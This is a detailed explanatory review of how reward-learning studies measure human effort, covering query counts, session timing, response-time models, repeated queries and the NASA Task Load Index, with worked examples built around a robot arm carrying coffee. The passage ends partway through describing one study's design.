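# Measuring user effort, workload and usability in reward-learning studies

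## What reward learning asks of people and what can be measured

Reward learning methods in robotics and machine learning infer what a person wants a machine to do from that person's input, so no programmer has to write the goal down. The person might show the task, choose between two attempts, rate one, push a robot onto a better path or explain in words what went wrong. All of this takes effort, and researchers often defend a new method by arguing that it takes less. They don't always measure effort the same way. Some count questions, some time the session, and some hand out a questionnaire afterwards.

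The running example is a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table, past an open laptop, while a person sits nearby. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar task to explain its method, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports a user study on one. The arm can move the cup across in many ways. Some pass over the laptop, some come uncomfortably close to the person, and some tilt the cup. The software can plan any of these motions, but it lacks the information to pick the one this person would like.

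### Reward functions and feature weights

A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches what a person wants. Robotics studies mostly use a weighted sum. They describe a path $\xi$ (one complete motion of the arm) by a list of measurable aspects, called features, and multiply each by a weight:

$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

The $\phi$ terms are the features, and the $w$ terms are the feature weights, which set how much each feature counts. For the coffee task, Merker and colleagues used distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table and how upright the cup stays.

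Suppose the reward has two features, and the person puts a weight of 0.8 on distance from herself and 0.6 on distance from the laptop, with both distances on a scale from 0 to 1. Path A stays far from the laptop (0.9) but passes close to her (0.3), so its reward is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.78. Path B passes nearer the laptop (0.4) but stays farther from her (0.8), so its reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.88, and she prefers it. Doubling both weights would not change that ranking, which is why researchers usually cap the length of the weight vector at 1 and care mainly about its direction.

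The designer normally supplies the features, and the algorithm learns only the weights. If the person dislikes motor noise and the designer didn't include noise as a feature, asking more questions won't fix the omission. Other work doesn't use a weighted sum. For example, in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict reward. Such a network has no short list of weights to compare with the person's own, so one of the accuracy measures below can't be used.

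### Kinds of input

A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour. The person moves the robot arm through the task by hand, or steers it with a keyboard or in virtual reality. In a preference query, the person sees two or more behaviours and chooses the one they prefer. A choice between two behaviours gives at most one bit of information, so the learner needs either many queries or well-chosen ones. Some interfaces add an "About Equal" button. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaced the buttons with a slider, so people could also show how strongly they preferred one behaviour.

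A rating scores a single behaviour, for instance from 1 to 10. A correction changes something the robot has proposed or is already doing. In Losey and colleagues' work, the person pushes the arm mid-task, and the arm revises its estimate of the weights and replans the rest of the motion. Language ranges from "keep it further from the laptop" to the more formal descriptions that Metz and colleagues define, which attach a value to a set of features rather than to a particular path. "Query" here means one request for input of any kind.

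In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons sorted these inputs by how much behaviour the person has to look at, how much they give back, how many times they can step in, and how many responses are possible. A choice between two paths has two possible responses, while a demonstration with four controls over ten time steps has $4^{10}$, a little over a million. They expected the burden to grow with the number of possible responses, but demonstrations were among the easiest inputs to use, presumably because people steering a simulated lunar lander don't consider every possible trajectory.

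### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from a choice, an algorithm needs a model of how people choose. Nearly all of this literature relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person picks path A over path B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}}$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the path with the higher reward. For a given $\beta$, the prediction depends only on the difference in reward between the paths. In the coffee example, B's reward is 0.10 higher. The model predicts that she picks B about 52% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 73% with $\beta = 10$, and 99% with $\beta = 50$.

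The model describes a person who has a fixed reward function in mind, weighs every feature in every query, and makes mistakes more often the closer the two options are, and for no other reason. Researchers usually also assume that each answer is independent of the ones before it, so the fortieth answer is as careful as the first. A difficult query makes the answer noisier, but the model doesn't represent how long the answer took or whether the person disliked giving it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The model correctly treats the reply as close to random and therefore of little use, but it leaves out the owner's irritation.

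Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Bıyık and colleagues handle the "About Equal" button with an extra parameter for the smallest difference a person can perceive. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient, and a coefficient of zero represents a person who ignored that feature when answering.

The same form also applies to inputs other than pairs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of input as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for a path. A thumbs-down, for example, is a choice of the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour they saw. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the idea to demonstrations, as a series of choices among the available actions, and to an off switch, as a choice between the halted path and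 the full one. Very different inputs can then be compared by how much information they give, but not by how much effort they take, because the formula has no term for the person's effort. Losey and colleagues do include such a term. Their reward function subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the torque the person applies to the robot arm, which accounts for the physical effort of pushing but not the mental effort of deciding where to push.

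### Simulated users

A simulated user is a program that answers queries using a reward function fixed in advance. The researcher draws a set of weights for this function, treats them as the truth, and generates the input that a person with those weights would give under some model of behaviour. For a preference query, the program computes the reward of each path and either draws an answer from the Bradley-Terry probabilities or always picks the path with the higher reward. A simulated user that makes no errors is called an oracle. The errors that researchers build into other simulated users vary considerably. For demonstrations, Bıyık and colleagues used a planner to search for the path with the highest true reward. For ratings, Metz and colleagues divided the range of true scores into ten equal bands and used the band number as the rating.

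Studies with simulated users are easy to run and repeat, and researchers can compare what the algorithm learned with the known true reward. But they can't measure fatigue or opinions of the interface. The number of queries is about the only kind of human effort that a simulation can estimate, and any errors in the model of behaviour carry over to that estimate.

### Measures of accuracy

A claim to have saved effort means little without a measure of how good the result was. One such measure, the alignment score, is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. If the coffee drinker's true weights are 0.8 for herself and 0.6 for the laptop, and the algorithm swaps them, the alignment score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

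Under the swapped weights, however, path A scores 0.90 and path B 0.80, so the arm takes the path she likes less. Normalized reward reflects this because it is the true reward of the behaviour that the learned reward function chooses, rescaled to the range available in the test set. If the worst path in the set has a true reward of 0.48 and the best has 0.88, then path A, at 0.78, gets (0.78 − 0.48) / (0.88 − 0.48) = 0.75. Merker and colleagues average over the 20 top-ranked test paths rather than using only the first. Wilde and colleagues report relative reward, which divides by the best achievable reward and would give the same path 0.78 / 0.88 = 0.89. Comparing results from two papers therefore requires checking the denominator first.

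The gap between the two kinds of measure also appears outside toy cases. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, compared randomly drawn weight vectors on three robot planning problems and found that alignment and relative reward correlated only weakly, with mean coefficients between 0.41 and 0.45. For one simulated user in a navigation task, an alignment of about 0.95 came with a relative reward under 0.25. Conversely, an imprecise estimate of the weights can lose no reward, because a planner often returns the same best path for a whole range of weights. Reward-based measures, however, describe only the scenes in the test set. On two of the three problems, relative reward in one scene was a poor guide to relative reward in another. If a study can report only one measure, normalized reward over several unseen scenes is the safer choice, since it at least measures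 behaviour.

Neither measure is available with real participants, because nobody knows the true weights behind their preferences. A study can instead ask participants to rate the final behaviour, then average their ratings. Bıyık and colleagues let 15 people train a robot arm, showed them the result, and had them rate statements such as "The robot did what I wanted" from 1 to 7. A study can also hold back some preference queries from training and count how many of the participant's answers the learned reward function predicts, say 8 out of 10. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that this doesn't require the true weights, though the result depends on which queries the researcher held back.

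### Four senses of effort

The first thing papers call effort is the amount of input, counted in queries, demonstrations or corrections. The second is time, which includes watching the options, deciding, and waiting for the machine. Waiting can take up most of that time. In the study by Bıyık and colleagues, one system took about 45 seconds to generate each of its 15 preference queries, or about eleven minutes in total. Participants preferred that system to one that learned from five demonstrations, but they did not rate it as significantly easier to train with, and several complained about the delay.

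Workload is how demanding people report a task to be, usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a six-item questionnaire. Usability concerns the whole system, including its controls and instructions, and is commonly measured with the ten-item System Usability Scale (SUS). Many studies also ask people to rate how easy a query was to answer. This rating, called perceived ease, is narrower than workload or usability.

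In the coffee study by Merker and colleagues, 12 participants answered the same number of preference queries in every condition. A better starting estimate of the weights, which steered the queries towards what the robot still had to learn, clearly raised normalized reward, but workload stayed about the same (25.1 out of 100 against 24.7). Telling participants which feature to attend to did lower workload, to about 17. The better starting estimate might well reduce the number of queries a person has to answer, but there is no sign that it made a fixed number of them less demanding.

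Even two measures of mental load can give conflicting results. Koppol and colleagues had 72 people work on image captions while watching for a circle to turn pink, assuming that slower reactions to the circle meant a heavier load. Of the four tasks, marking the parts of an image that justified a caption took participants longest and was the one they rated most effortful, yet they also reacted to the circle fastest during it. The researchers suspect that the slower task gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle.

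Papers on two competing methods can both fairly claim "less effort" in their titles if they report different measures, as an invented example shows. Two methods teach the arm to carry the coffee equally well. Method X asks 12 queries, each of which takes 40 seconds to compute and 20 seconds to answer, so the session lasts 12 minutes. Method Y asks 30 ready-made queries at 10 seconds each, so the session lasts 5 minutes. Participants rate the workload at 35 for X and 50 for Y, which they find relentless. On the SUS, where higher is better, X scores 55 because of the waiting and Y scores 75. The paper on X could truthfully report 60% fewer queries and a lower workload, and the paper on Y less than half the session time and a more usable system.

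| Measure | What it captures | When researchers take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of queries or demonstrations | Amount of input | During teaching, with people or simulated users | How long or hard each one was |
| Time | Minutes spent watching, deciding and waiting | During teaching | Whether the time was demanding or merely dull |
| NASA-TLX | Reported workload | After each condition | Which query caused it |
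| Perceived ease | How easy queries were to answer | After a query or a block of queries | The rest of the system, and the total burden |
| SUS | Usability of the whole system | After using the system | Accuracy, and the difficulty of single queries |
| Alignment score | Match between learned and true weights | After teaching, or after each query | Whether the robot picks a good path |
| Normalized reward | True quality of the chosen behaviour | After teaching, or after each query, on a test set | Performance in scenes outside the test set |
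| Prediction of held-back answers | Fit to the participant's own choices | After teaching | Quality of the behaviour itself |
| Rating of the final behaviour | Whether the participant likes the result | After the participant has watched the robot | Faults that the scenes on show did not bring out |

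## Counting queries and timing answers

Most reward-learning papers report user effort as a number of queries. A count is exact, and readers can compare it across papers more easily than questionnaire scores. Researchers can also get counts from simulated users before recruiting any participants.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players with as few queries as possible. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. Each robot task took 700 answers and each Atari game took 5,500. At three to five seconds per answer, an experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The human answers were usually about as useful as simulated ones or somewhat less useful.

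Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but used less than ten times as much human time. They asked people to compare short clips, whereas Akrour and colleagues had used whole trajectories. They put the cost of five hours of labour at the US minimum wage at about $36, compared with about $25 for a day of computing, and argued that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

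### What a query count leaves out

Queries can differ greatly in how much the person has to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while to work out what was happening. With longer clips, evaluation time grew roughly in line with clip length. A method can therefore reduce its query count by showing longer clips without saving people any time.

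Answer time also depends on what is on the screen. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025), participants judged which of two traffic simulations looked more realistic. The average answer took 0.7 seconds with the fewest road users on screen and 42.1 seconds with the most. The researchers call this study rough, but imprecise timing is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference.

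Adding options has a similar effect. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), participants either picked the most positive word from a set or ranked the whole set. Answers took longer as the sets grew, and the increase was steeper for ranking, so the researchers measured the effort of a query in expected seconds. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends larger sets when human labels are scarce, partly because it claims that picking a winner from N options takes at most $\log_2 N$ pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Eight options take three rounds but seven comparisons, so the extra work per query is larger than the paper suggests.

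The choice of unit can even change which method looks faster. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared two long responses from a language model and also marked passages in them. This took 455 seconds on average, against 419 for the comparison alone, but it raised the number of training pairs per comparison from 1 to about 10.4. Marking passages therefore made each comparison 9% slower but produced training pairs more than nine times as fast.

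Some answers never reach the learner. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot replies that did or didn't draw on stored personal details. The researchers collected 1,047 judgements. Removing 75 deliberate repeats, 151 answers that failed quality checks and 148 ties left 673 clear choices, and the main experiments used only the 291 in which a participant had called one reply "much better". Reporting only those 291 queries would leave out nearly three quarters of the judgements participants made.

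Researchers also treat ties differently. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equal or impossible to compare. They kept the equal pairs, splitting the label evenly between the two clips, and discarded the incomparable ones. The interface in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) discouraged "equal" answers and displayed each clip's score to help with close calls, so a low number of ties in that study partly reflects the instructions. Practice tasks are also easy to leave out of the count. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), 30 of each annotator's 330 tasks were practice before the main study.

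Some interfaces have no queries to count. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 participants designed signals for a robot. They spent an average of 415 seconds with an interface that asked queries and 654 seconds with one that let them search freely. Both interfaces can be compared by time, but participants spent some of the extra four minutes trying out what the robot could do, which they may not have minded.

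### The parts of a session

Session time is the set-up time plus the number of queries multiplied by the average time each one takes:

$$T = T_{\text{setup}} + n\,(t_{\text{watch}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{answer}} + t_{\text{wait}})$$

Set-up covers instructions and practice. The count $n$ includes every query the participant saw, whether or not the learner used the answer. For each query, software can log the rest by recording when the options appear, when each playback starts and stops, when the participant first selects an option, when they submit, and when the next query appears.

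People start deciding while they watch, so the boundary between watching and deciding is a convention. A workable one is to count watching time until every option has played once and deciding time from then until the first selection, with replays logged separately. Answering time runs from the first selection to submission, which is short for a button press and longer if the form also asks for a confidence rating or a comment. Waiting time runs from submission until the next query appears.

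Studies also need a rule for handling breaks. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) removed idle pauses longer than 30 seconds from its interface logs. The text-span study dropped items whose times were more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median. Either rule can delete real effort. For example, someone who watches a 40-second robot video without touching the mouse would be logged as idle. It is safer to report the total both with and without the exclusions.

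Studies should report the time users spend waiting for queries separately from the time they spend answering them. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) reports an average of 36 seconds to generate one query for a driving task and 146 seconds for a simulated swimmer. A person who answers 60 queries about the swimmer would therefore wait almost two and a half hours. Generating ten queries at once reduced the average to about 3 seconds per query, or about three minutes for all 60.

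Those 3 seconds are an average over a batch, so in practice the person answers ten queries without delay and then waits about half a minute. Batching may also require more queries overall, because the learner can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second query. Batching accounts for only part of the speed-up, because the batch methods also picked from 500,000 ready-made queries, while the slow method built each one from scratch.

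Methods that retrain the robot between rounds can keep people waiting even longer. In *RIME* (2024), labelling a hopping-robot task took about 5 minutes of actual work but occupied each annotator for about 20. In *DAPPER* (2025), one round of learning took 13 to 14 minutes, including 12 to 13 minutes to train the robot's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues let people answer queries while training ran.

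### A worked case: 40 vibrations

*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to apply the breakdown to a real study. Thirteen participants aged 18 to 43 held an Xbox controller and compared pairs of vibrations that differed in intensity, rhythm, pulse length and the balance between the controller's two motors. They could replay each vibration as often as they liked. After each choice, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The learner gave less weight to unsure answers and picked the next pair by information gain.

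The 40 comparisons took 763 seconds on average (standard deviation 189), or about 19 seconds each. Each vibration lasts 3 seconds, so playing both once takes 6 seconds per comparison and 240 seconds in all. The other 523 seconds went on replays, deciding, selecting, rating confidence and any waiting. The paper doesn't break this time down, and the logs it describes record choices and confidence but not replay counts or the time taken for each answer. A designer trying to shorten the session therefore couldn't tell whether to speed up the software or choose more distinct vibrations.

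Times varied widely between participants, with one standard deviation either side of the mean running from about 14 to 24 seconds per comparison. With only 13 people, the 95% confidence interval for the mean total time is roughly 650 to 880 seconds. That total covers the 40 learning comparisons but not the four validation queries that followed, or the three times participants tuned their own favourite vibration by hand.

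Participants rated each NASA-TLX item from 0 to 20. The mean was 3.71, equivalent to about 19 out of 100. Effort was highest at 7.69, then mental demand at 5.15, temporal demand at 3.00, physical demand at 2.54, performance at 2.23 (where low means they felt successful) and frustration at 1.62. The standard deviation for effort was 6.49, so some participants reported much more effort than others. The study had no second method for comparison, so the low scores describe the workload of this task but do not show that choosing queries by information gain reduced it.

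The learned model correctly predicted 48 of the 52 validation answers (92.3%). This was a fairly easy test, because most of the pairs compared the predicted best vibration with a middling or poor one. Still, about 13 minutes seems a short time to get a usable model of someone's taste in vibrations.

### Why some answers are slow

Suppose the coffee drinker takes 20 seconds to choose between two paths for the robot arm. Perhaps she likes them almost equally. Perhaps she has a clear favourite and is simply a careful person who checks everything twice. The drift-diffusion model from psychology allows for both explanations. It treats a decision as a random walk in which evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$, the difference in reward, until it reaches a barrier at $+a$ or $-a$. A careful person has a higher barrier. The model gives

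$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad E[\text{decision time}] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 2a$. The second adds a prediction about time, shown here in arbitrary units:

| Reward difference $v$ | Barrier $a$ | Mean decision time | Chance of picking the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
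| 0.5 | 2 | 3.05 | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | over 99.9% |

A hasty person with a weak preference (0.92) and a careful person with a strong one (1.00) take almost the same time. The barrier should stay roughly constant within one person, in which case slower answers point to weaker preferences.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) builds on this. If someone picks the same option every time, only their speed can show whether the preference is strong or very strong. The method divides the average choice (coded +1 or −1) by the average decision time, and under the model this ratio equals $v/a$. The researchers also set the learner's budget in seconds instead of queries. This matters because a learner that relies on choices alone gains most from queries where the person likes both options about equally, and these take people longest to answer.

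In simulations built from three datasets of real choices and response times, using decision times as well as choices reduced mistakes in finding the person's favourite option. Deliberately asking about close calls did worse than either alternative. However, the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, which gives it a considerable advantage.

In later theoretical work, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes training on choices and times together in a way that keeps small errors in the timing model from biasing the learned reward. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use times to recover the average preference of a group of anonymous people, since choices alone aren't always enough to do this. If one person favours A by 3 and two people favour B by 1, A is ahead by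 a third of a point on average, but with a barrier of 1 only about 41% of answers would go to A. Response times can show that the first person feels more strongly.

But the argument holds only if everyone has the same barrier, and differences in caution between people are what make a slow answer ambiguous. Echenique and colleagues discuss what happens when this assumption fails. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt to people whose preferences are new to the learner, but fixes the barrier at one half for everyone.

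*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by ranking each annotator's response times separately. With simulated times, the method matched a standard Bradley-Terry learner's performance with 61% to 83% as much data. With real times from MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, it performed poorly, probably because the recorded times included stating the strength of the preference, rating several categories and writing justifications. On the same data, agreement between annotators was a much better guide to preference strength than response time.

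For now, response time is safer as a measure of user effort than of how much someone cares. The MultiPref result is also a practical reason to log the moment of choice separately from the rest of the form, since it can't be recovered afterwards. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record times.

### Repeated queries

Asking the same question twice helps to show whether a participant is slow because they are careful or because the options seem almost equally good. A careful participant gives the same answer both times, while someone who finds the choice difficult often changes their mind. Repeated questions can also identify participants who have stopped paying attention.

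In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and rejudged a total of 75 of their earlier pairs. They chose the same side in 68.0% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The gap is in the expected direction but could be due to chance with so few answers (two-proportion test, p ≈ 0.17).

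When a participant answers the same query twice, the agreement rate understates how reliably they pick the option they prefer. If they pick it with probability $p$, two independent answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 68% agreement corresponds to $p = 0.8$. Pure guessing gives 50% agreement. Even a conscientious participant will often switch answers on a close call, so repeating one reveals little about attention. Repeats meant to catch carelessness should use pairs with an obvious difference.

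Swapping the sides of a repeated pair also catches people who always press the left button, since they would pass every exact repeat. Zhang and colleagues repeated one pair with the sides swapped, but someone who guesses has a 50% chance of passing a single repeat. The chance of passing all five of five repeats by guessing is about 3%. The study's repeat also came at the end, among the four validation queries, so it couldn't show whether answers got worse over the 40 learning rounds. Detecting fatigue requires repeats at several points, including some early pairs shown again late in the session.

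*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates kinds of inconsistency by what they suggest about the person answering. Answers that change over time suggest the person had no settled view, answers that change with the wording suggest they formed one on the spot, and answers that change with the order of the options suggest carelessness or a failure to follow the task. Checking whether a person's answers are consistent also suits matters of taste, where no expert can supply a right answer. The analysis in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) found that self-consistency was better than comparison with experts for assessing annotators over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when opinion on the items was close to evenly split.

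Some signs of fatigue can be measured without extra queries. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked runs of identical labels from three annotators. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, with a clear trend for two of the three annotators. In preference queries, if the software randomizes which option appears on the left, runs of "left" or "right" answers should average about two, whatever the person prefers. Faster answers are a warning sign only if consistency also falls, since people speed up with practice. Many studies keep sessions short, as in *CRED* (2026), where participants answered six queries per task and the researchers limited the study to three conditions to avoid tiring them.

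### What to report

A paper that claims to save people effort should give at least the following, per participant and per condition:

- The number of queries shown, answered, skipped, tied, discarded and finally used for learning, and whether the researchers fixed that number in advance.
- The number and length of the clips or other options in each query, and how often participants replayed them.
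- Time spent on instructions and practice.
- The median and spread of watching, deciding, answering and waiting times, plus the full session time, with the rule for removing breaks and the hardware that computed the queries.
- The number of repeated queries, the gap between first and second showing, whether the sides were swapped, and the agreement rate for clear and close pairs separately.

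## Measuring workload with the NASA Task Load Index

Query counts and session times record what participants did, but not how demanding they found it. Researchers usually measure this with the NASA-TLX. It had more than 19,000 citations when Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) reviewed its use in human-computer interaction (HCI). In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, they urged researchers to use it more carefully.

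Hart and Staveland designed the questionnaire for aviation research and presented it in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988). They collected ratings of ten possible sources of workload in 16 experiments, from simple mental and manual tasks to aircraft simulations, and used the results to settle on six items. They defined workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. Workload therefore depends on the person as well as the task, so two people who guide the same robot arm through the same motion can truthfully report different workloads.

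### The six items

| Item | What participants rate | Ends of the scale | Possible source in the coffee task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and looking the task took | Low to high | Comparing two paths on four features |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling, turning or other activity it took | Low to high | Guiding the arm by hand |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | Low to high | Queries that follow one another quickly |
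| Performance | How successful they think they were, and how satisfied they are with that | Good to poor | Doubt about whether the answers taught the robot the right thing |
| Effort | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did | Low to high | Replaying close pairs several times |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt, as opposed to relaxed and content | Low to high | Being asked about things that don't matter |

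Participants in the original studies marked a point on an unnumbered 12-centimetre line with a word at each end, and the researchers converted each mark to a number from 1 to 100. The version that Babaei and colleagues describe has 21 positions, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Hart and Staveland thought 10 to 20 steps were about right, because people tend to answer in round numbers and can't make very fine distinctions. Other studies, such as Zhang and colleagues', use a scale from 0 to 20.

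The performance item runs from good to poor, so a higher number means more workload on every item and no scores need reversing. But participants can easily misread it. If someone who feels successful means to answer 10 but assumes the right-hand end means "good" and marks 90, her average over the six items rises by 80/6, or about 13 points. That is nearly twice the largest difference between conditions in the studies below. It's worth explaining the direction of this item before the first questionnaire and checking any answer that looks out of place.

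The performance item also fits preference queries poorly. A pilot can usually tell whether a landing went well, but people who choose between two robot paths rarely find out whether their choices taught the robot anything. Their performance ratings probably reflect confidence more than success.

### Raw and weighted scores

The original procedure has a second part. After the task, participants see every possible pair of items, 15 in all, and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick an item, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. If $r_i$ is the rating of item $i$ and $c_i$ is the number of times the participant picked it, the two scores are

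$$\text{raw TLX} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} r_i, \qquad \text{weighted TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} c_i r_i$$

Here is an invented participant who has just guided the robot arm through the coffee task by hand:

| Item | Rating | Times picked | Rating × times picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Physical demand | 45 | 5 | 225 |
| Temporal demand | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance | 20 | 2 | 40 |
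| Effort | 35 | 4 | 140 |
| Frustration | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 160 | 15 | 510 |

Her raw TLX is 160/6 = 26.7 and her weighted TLX is 510/15 = 34.0. The weighted score is higher because she most often picked the items she rated highest. Time pressure doesn't count toward the weighted score because she never picked it.

Hart and Staveland had earlier tried weights based on what each person thought workload meant in general. These reduced the variation between people, but the scores were hardly more sensitive to changes in the task than a single overall rating, so Hart and Staveland switched to weights for the specific task. These weights show which factors contribute most to the load, separately from the ratings of how large each factor is. In a validation study with six men and 13 tasks, for example, participants picked physical demand as the main source of load in one tracking task but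 rated it at only 26.

In NASA's manual for the computerized version, weights and ratings are still two parts of one procedure. NASA also provides an iOS app and a paper form, and recommends reading the manual, which includes the cards for the 15 comparisons, before using either. Many researchers skip the comparisons and report raw TLX, which Babaei and colleagues describe as the currently recommended approach. A paper should state whether its score is weighted or raw, since both run up to 100 and can differ by several points for the same answers.

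### When to give it

Researchers usually give the NASA Task Load Index straight after each condition, once a participant has finished all the queries for one version of the system. Hart and Staveland point out that people rarely put a number on how demanding a task feels while they are doing it, and that each moment soon displaces the memory of the last. A single questionnaire at the end of a session with four conditions would mostly measure what participants remember of the first three.

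Giving the questionnaire after every query makes it a large part of the participant's work. In the October 2026 study by Merker and colleagues, described below, each participant answered 80 preference queries across four conditions. One questionnaire per condition required 24 ratings, but one per query would have required 480, and participants might well have found those more tiring than the queries.

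Even when participants give only one score per condition, it is unclear how they arrive at it. Babaei and colleagues discuss a framework that separates peak workload, average workload and accumulated workload (average workload multiplied by time), and conclude that ratings reflect an unknown mixture of the three. This matters for reward learning because a method that halves the number of queries should halve the accumulated workload but may leave the average unchanged. If participants rate the average, their scores won't show the benefit. Multiplying the TLX score by the session time isn't a safe correction, since the score may already include some effect of duration, so it is better to report the score and the time side by side.

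People also judge a task against whatever they have just done. Hart and Staveland recommend showing participants examples of the easiest and hardest tasks before they rate anything, so that everyone starts with a similar idea of the range. A preference study could begin with a few practice queries of each kind, then present the conditions in a balanced order.

### Shortened and altered versions

Researchers often change the questionnaire to suit their study. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani et al., 2024) studied a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves and sometimes asks for help picking up food. In an online study, participants did a distracting task, such as adding numbers or transcribing a video, while the "robot" interrupted them every one or two minutes. They rated their workload after every query and again at the end of each condition. The researchers needed ratings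 after every query, rather than a single score per condition, to see how workload changed from one query to the next and train a model to predict it.

To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers merged mental and physical demand into one item, which left five items, each with a 5-point scale. They combined three of the answers into a weighted average from 0 to 1. The average was 0.36 for 89 people without mobility limitations and 0.40 for a group of 14 people with mobility limitations and three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations. The researchers can compare these two averages with each other, but 0.40 on this scale doesn't correspond to 40 on the NASA-TLX, because the items, response options and weights are all different.

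Each of these changes has a drawback. On a 5-point scale, adjacent answers are 25 points apart when converted to the 0 to 100 range. Hart and Staveland warn that scales with fewer than six or seven steps are particularly prone to distortion near the ends, where answers to easy preference queries tend to fall. Merging mental and physical demand makes it impossible to tell whether a robot is tiring people mentally or physically. Dropping an item changes the total even if nobody's experience has changed, and the comparison of preference queries with demonstrations below includes an example.

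Babaei and colleagues found two versions even on NASA's website, one with scales from "low" to "high" and one with scales from "very low" to "very high". They also mention specialized versions for surgery and virtual reality. A study that uses an altered version can still compare its own conditions if the wording stays the same throughout. It should print the exact items and, if it calls the result a NASA-TLX score, say that the version was altered.

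### The October 2026 study of targeted queries

Merker and colleagues asked whether a robot could learn more from preference queries if it had information about which feature its earlier teacher had neglected. Their coffee task began with demonstrations from a simulated user who ignored one feature, distance to either the laptop or the person, so every participant started with a robot whose training had the same gap.

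One of the two things the study varied was the prior, the robot's estimate of the feature weights before it receives any answers. The uninformed prior was based on everything the demonstrations implied, including anything misleading about the neglected feature. The informed prior used what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features but not what they implied about the neglected one. It also included the assumption that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, had weights near zero. The robot chose queries by information gain with both priors, but with the informed prior most of its uncertainty was about the neglected feature, so its queries focused on that feature.

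The researchers also varied whether participants got an explanation. In half the conditions, a message before the queries named the feature the robot was uncertain about and asked participants to focus on it. In the other half, participants simply chose the path they preferred.

Crossing the two factors gives four conditions, and all 12 participants completed each one. Nine were women, two were men and one preferred not to say, and their mean age was 23.8. In each condition, participants first watched three example paths that scored well on the true reward function. They then answered 10 queries for a task whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and 10 for a task whose demonstrations had neglected the person. Each query played two simulated paths side by side, and participants could replay them as often as they liked. The researchers balanced the order of conditions and of tasks. Participants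 filled in the NASA-TLX after each condition and ranked the four conditions at the end.

The researchers told participants that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from both the laptop and the person. This gave the researchers a known reward function for calculating normalized reward. They also gave the robot the correct diagnosis of which feature was neglected, so the results show what explanations and informed priors can do when the diagnosis is right.

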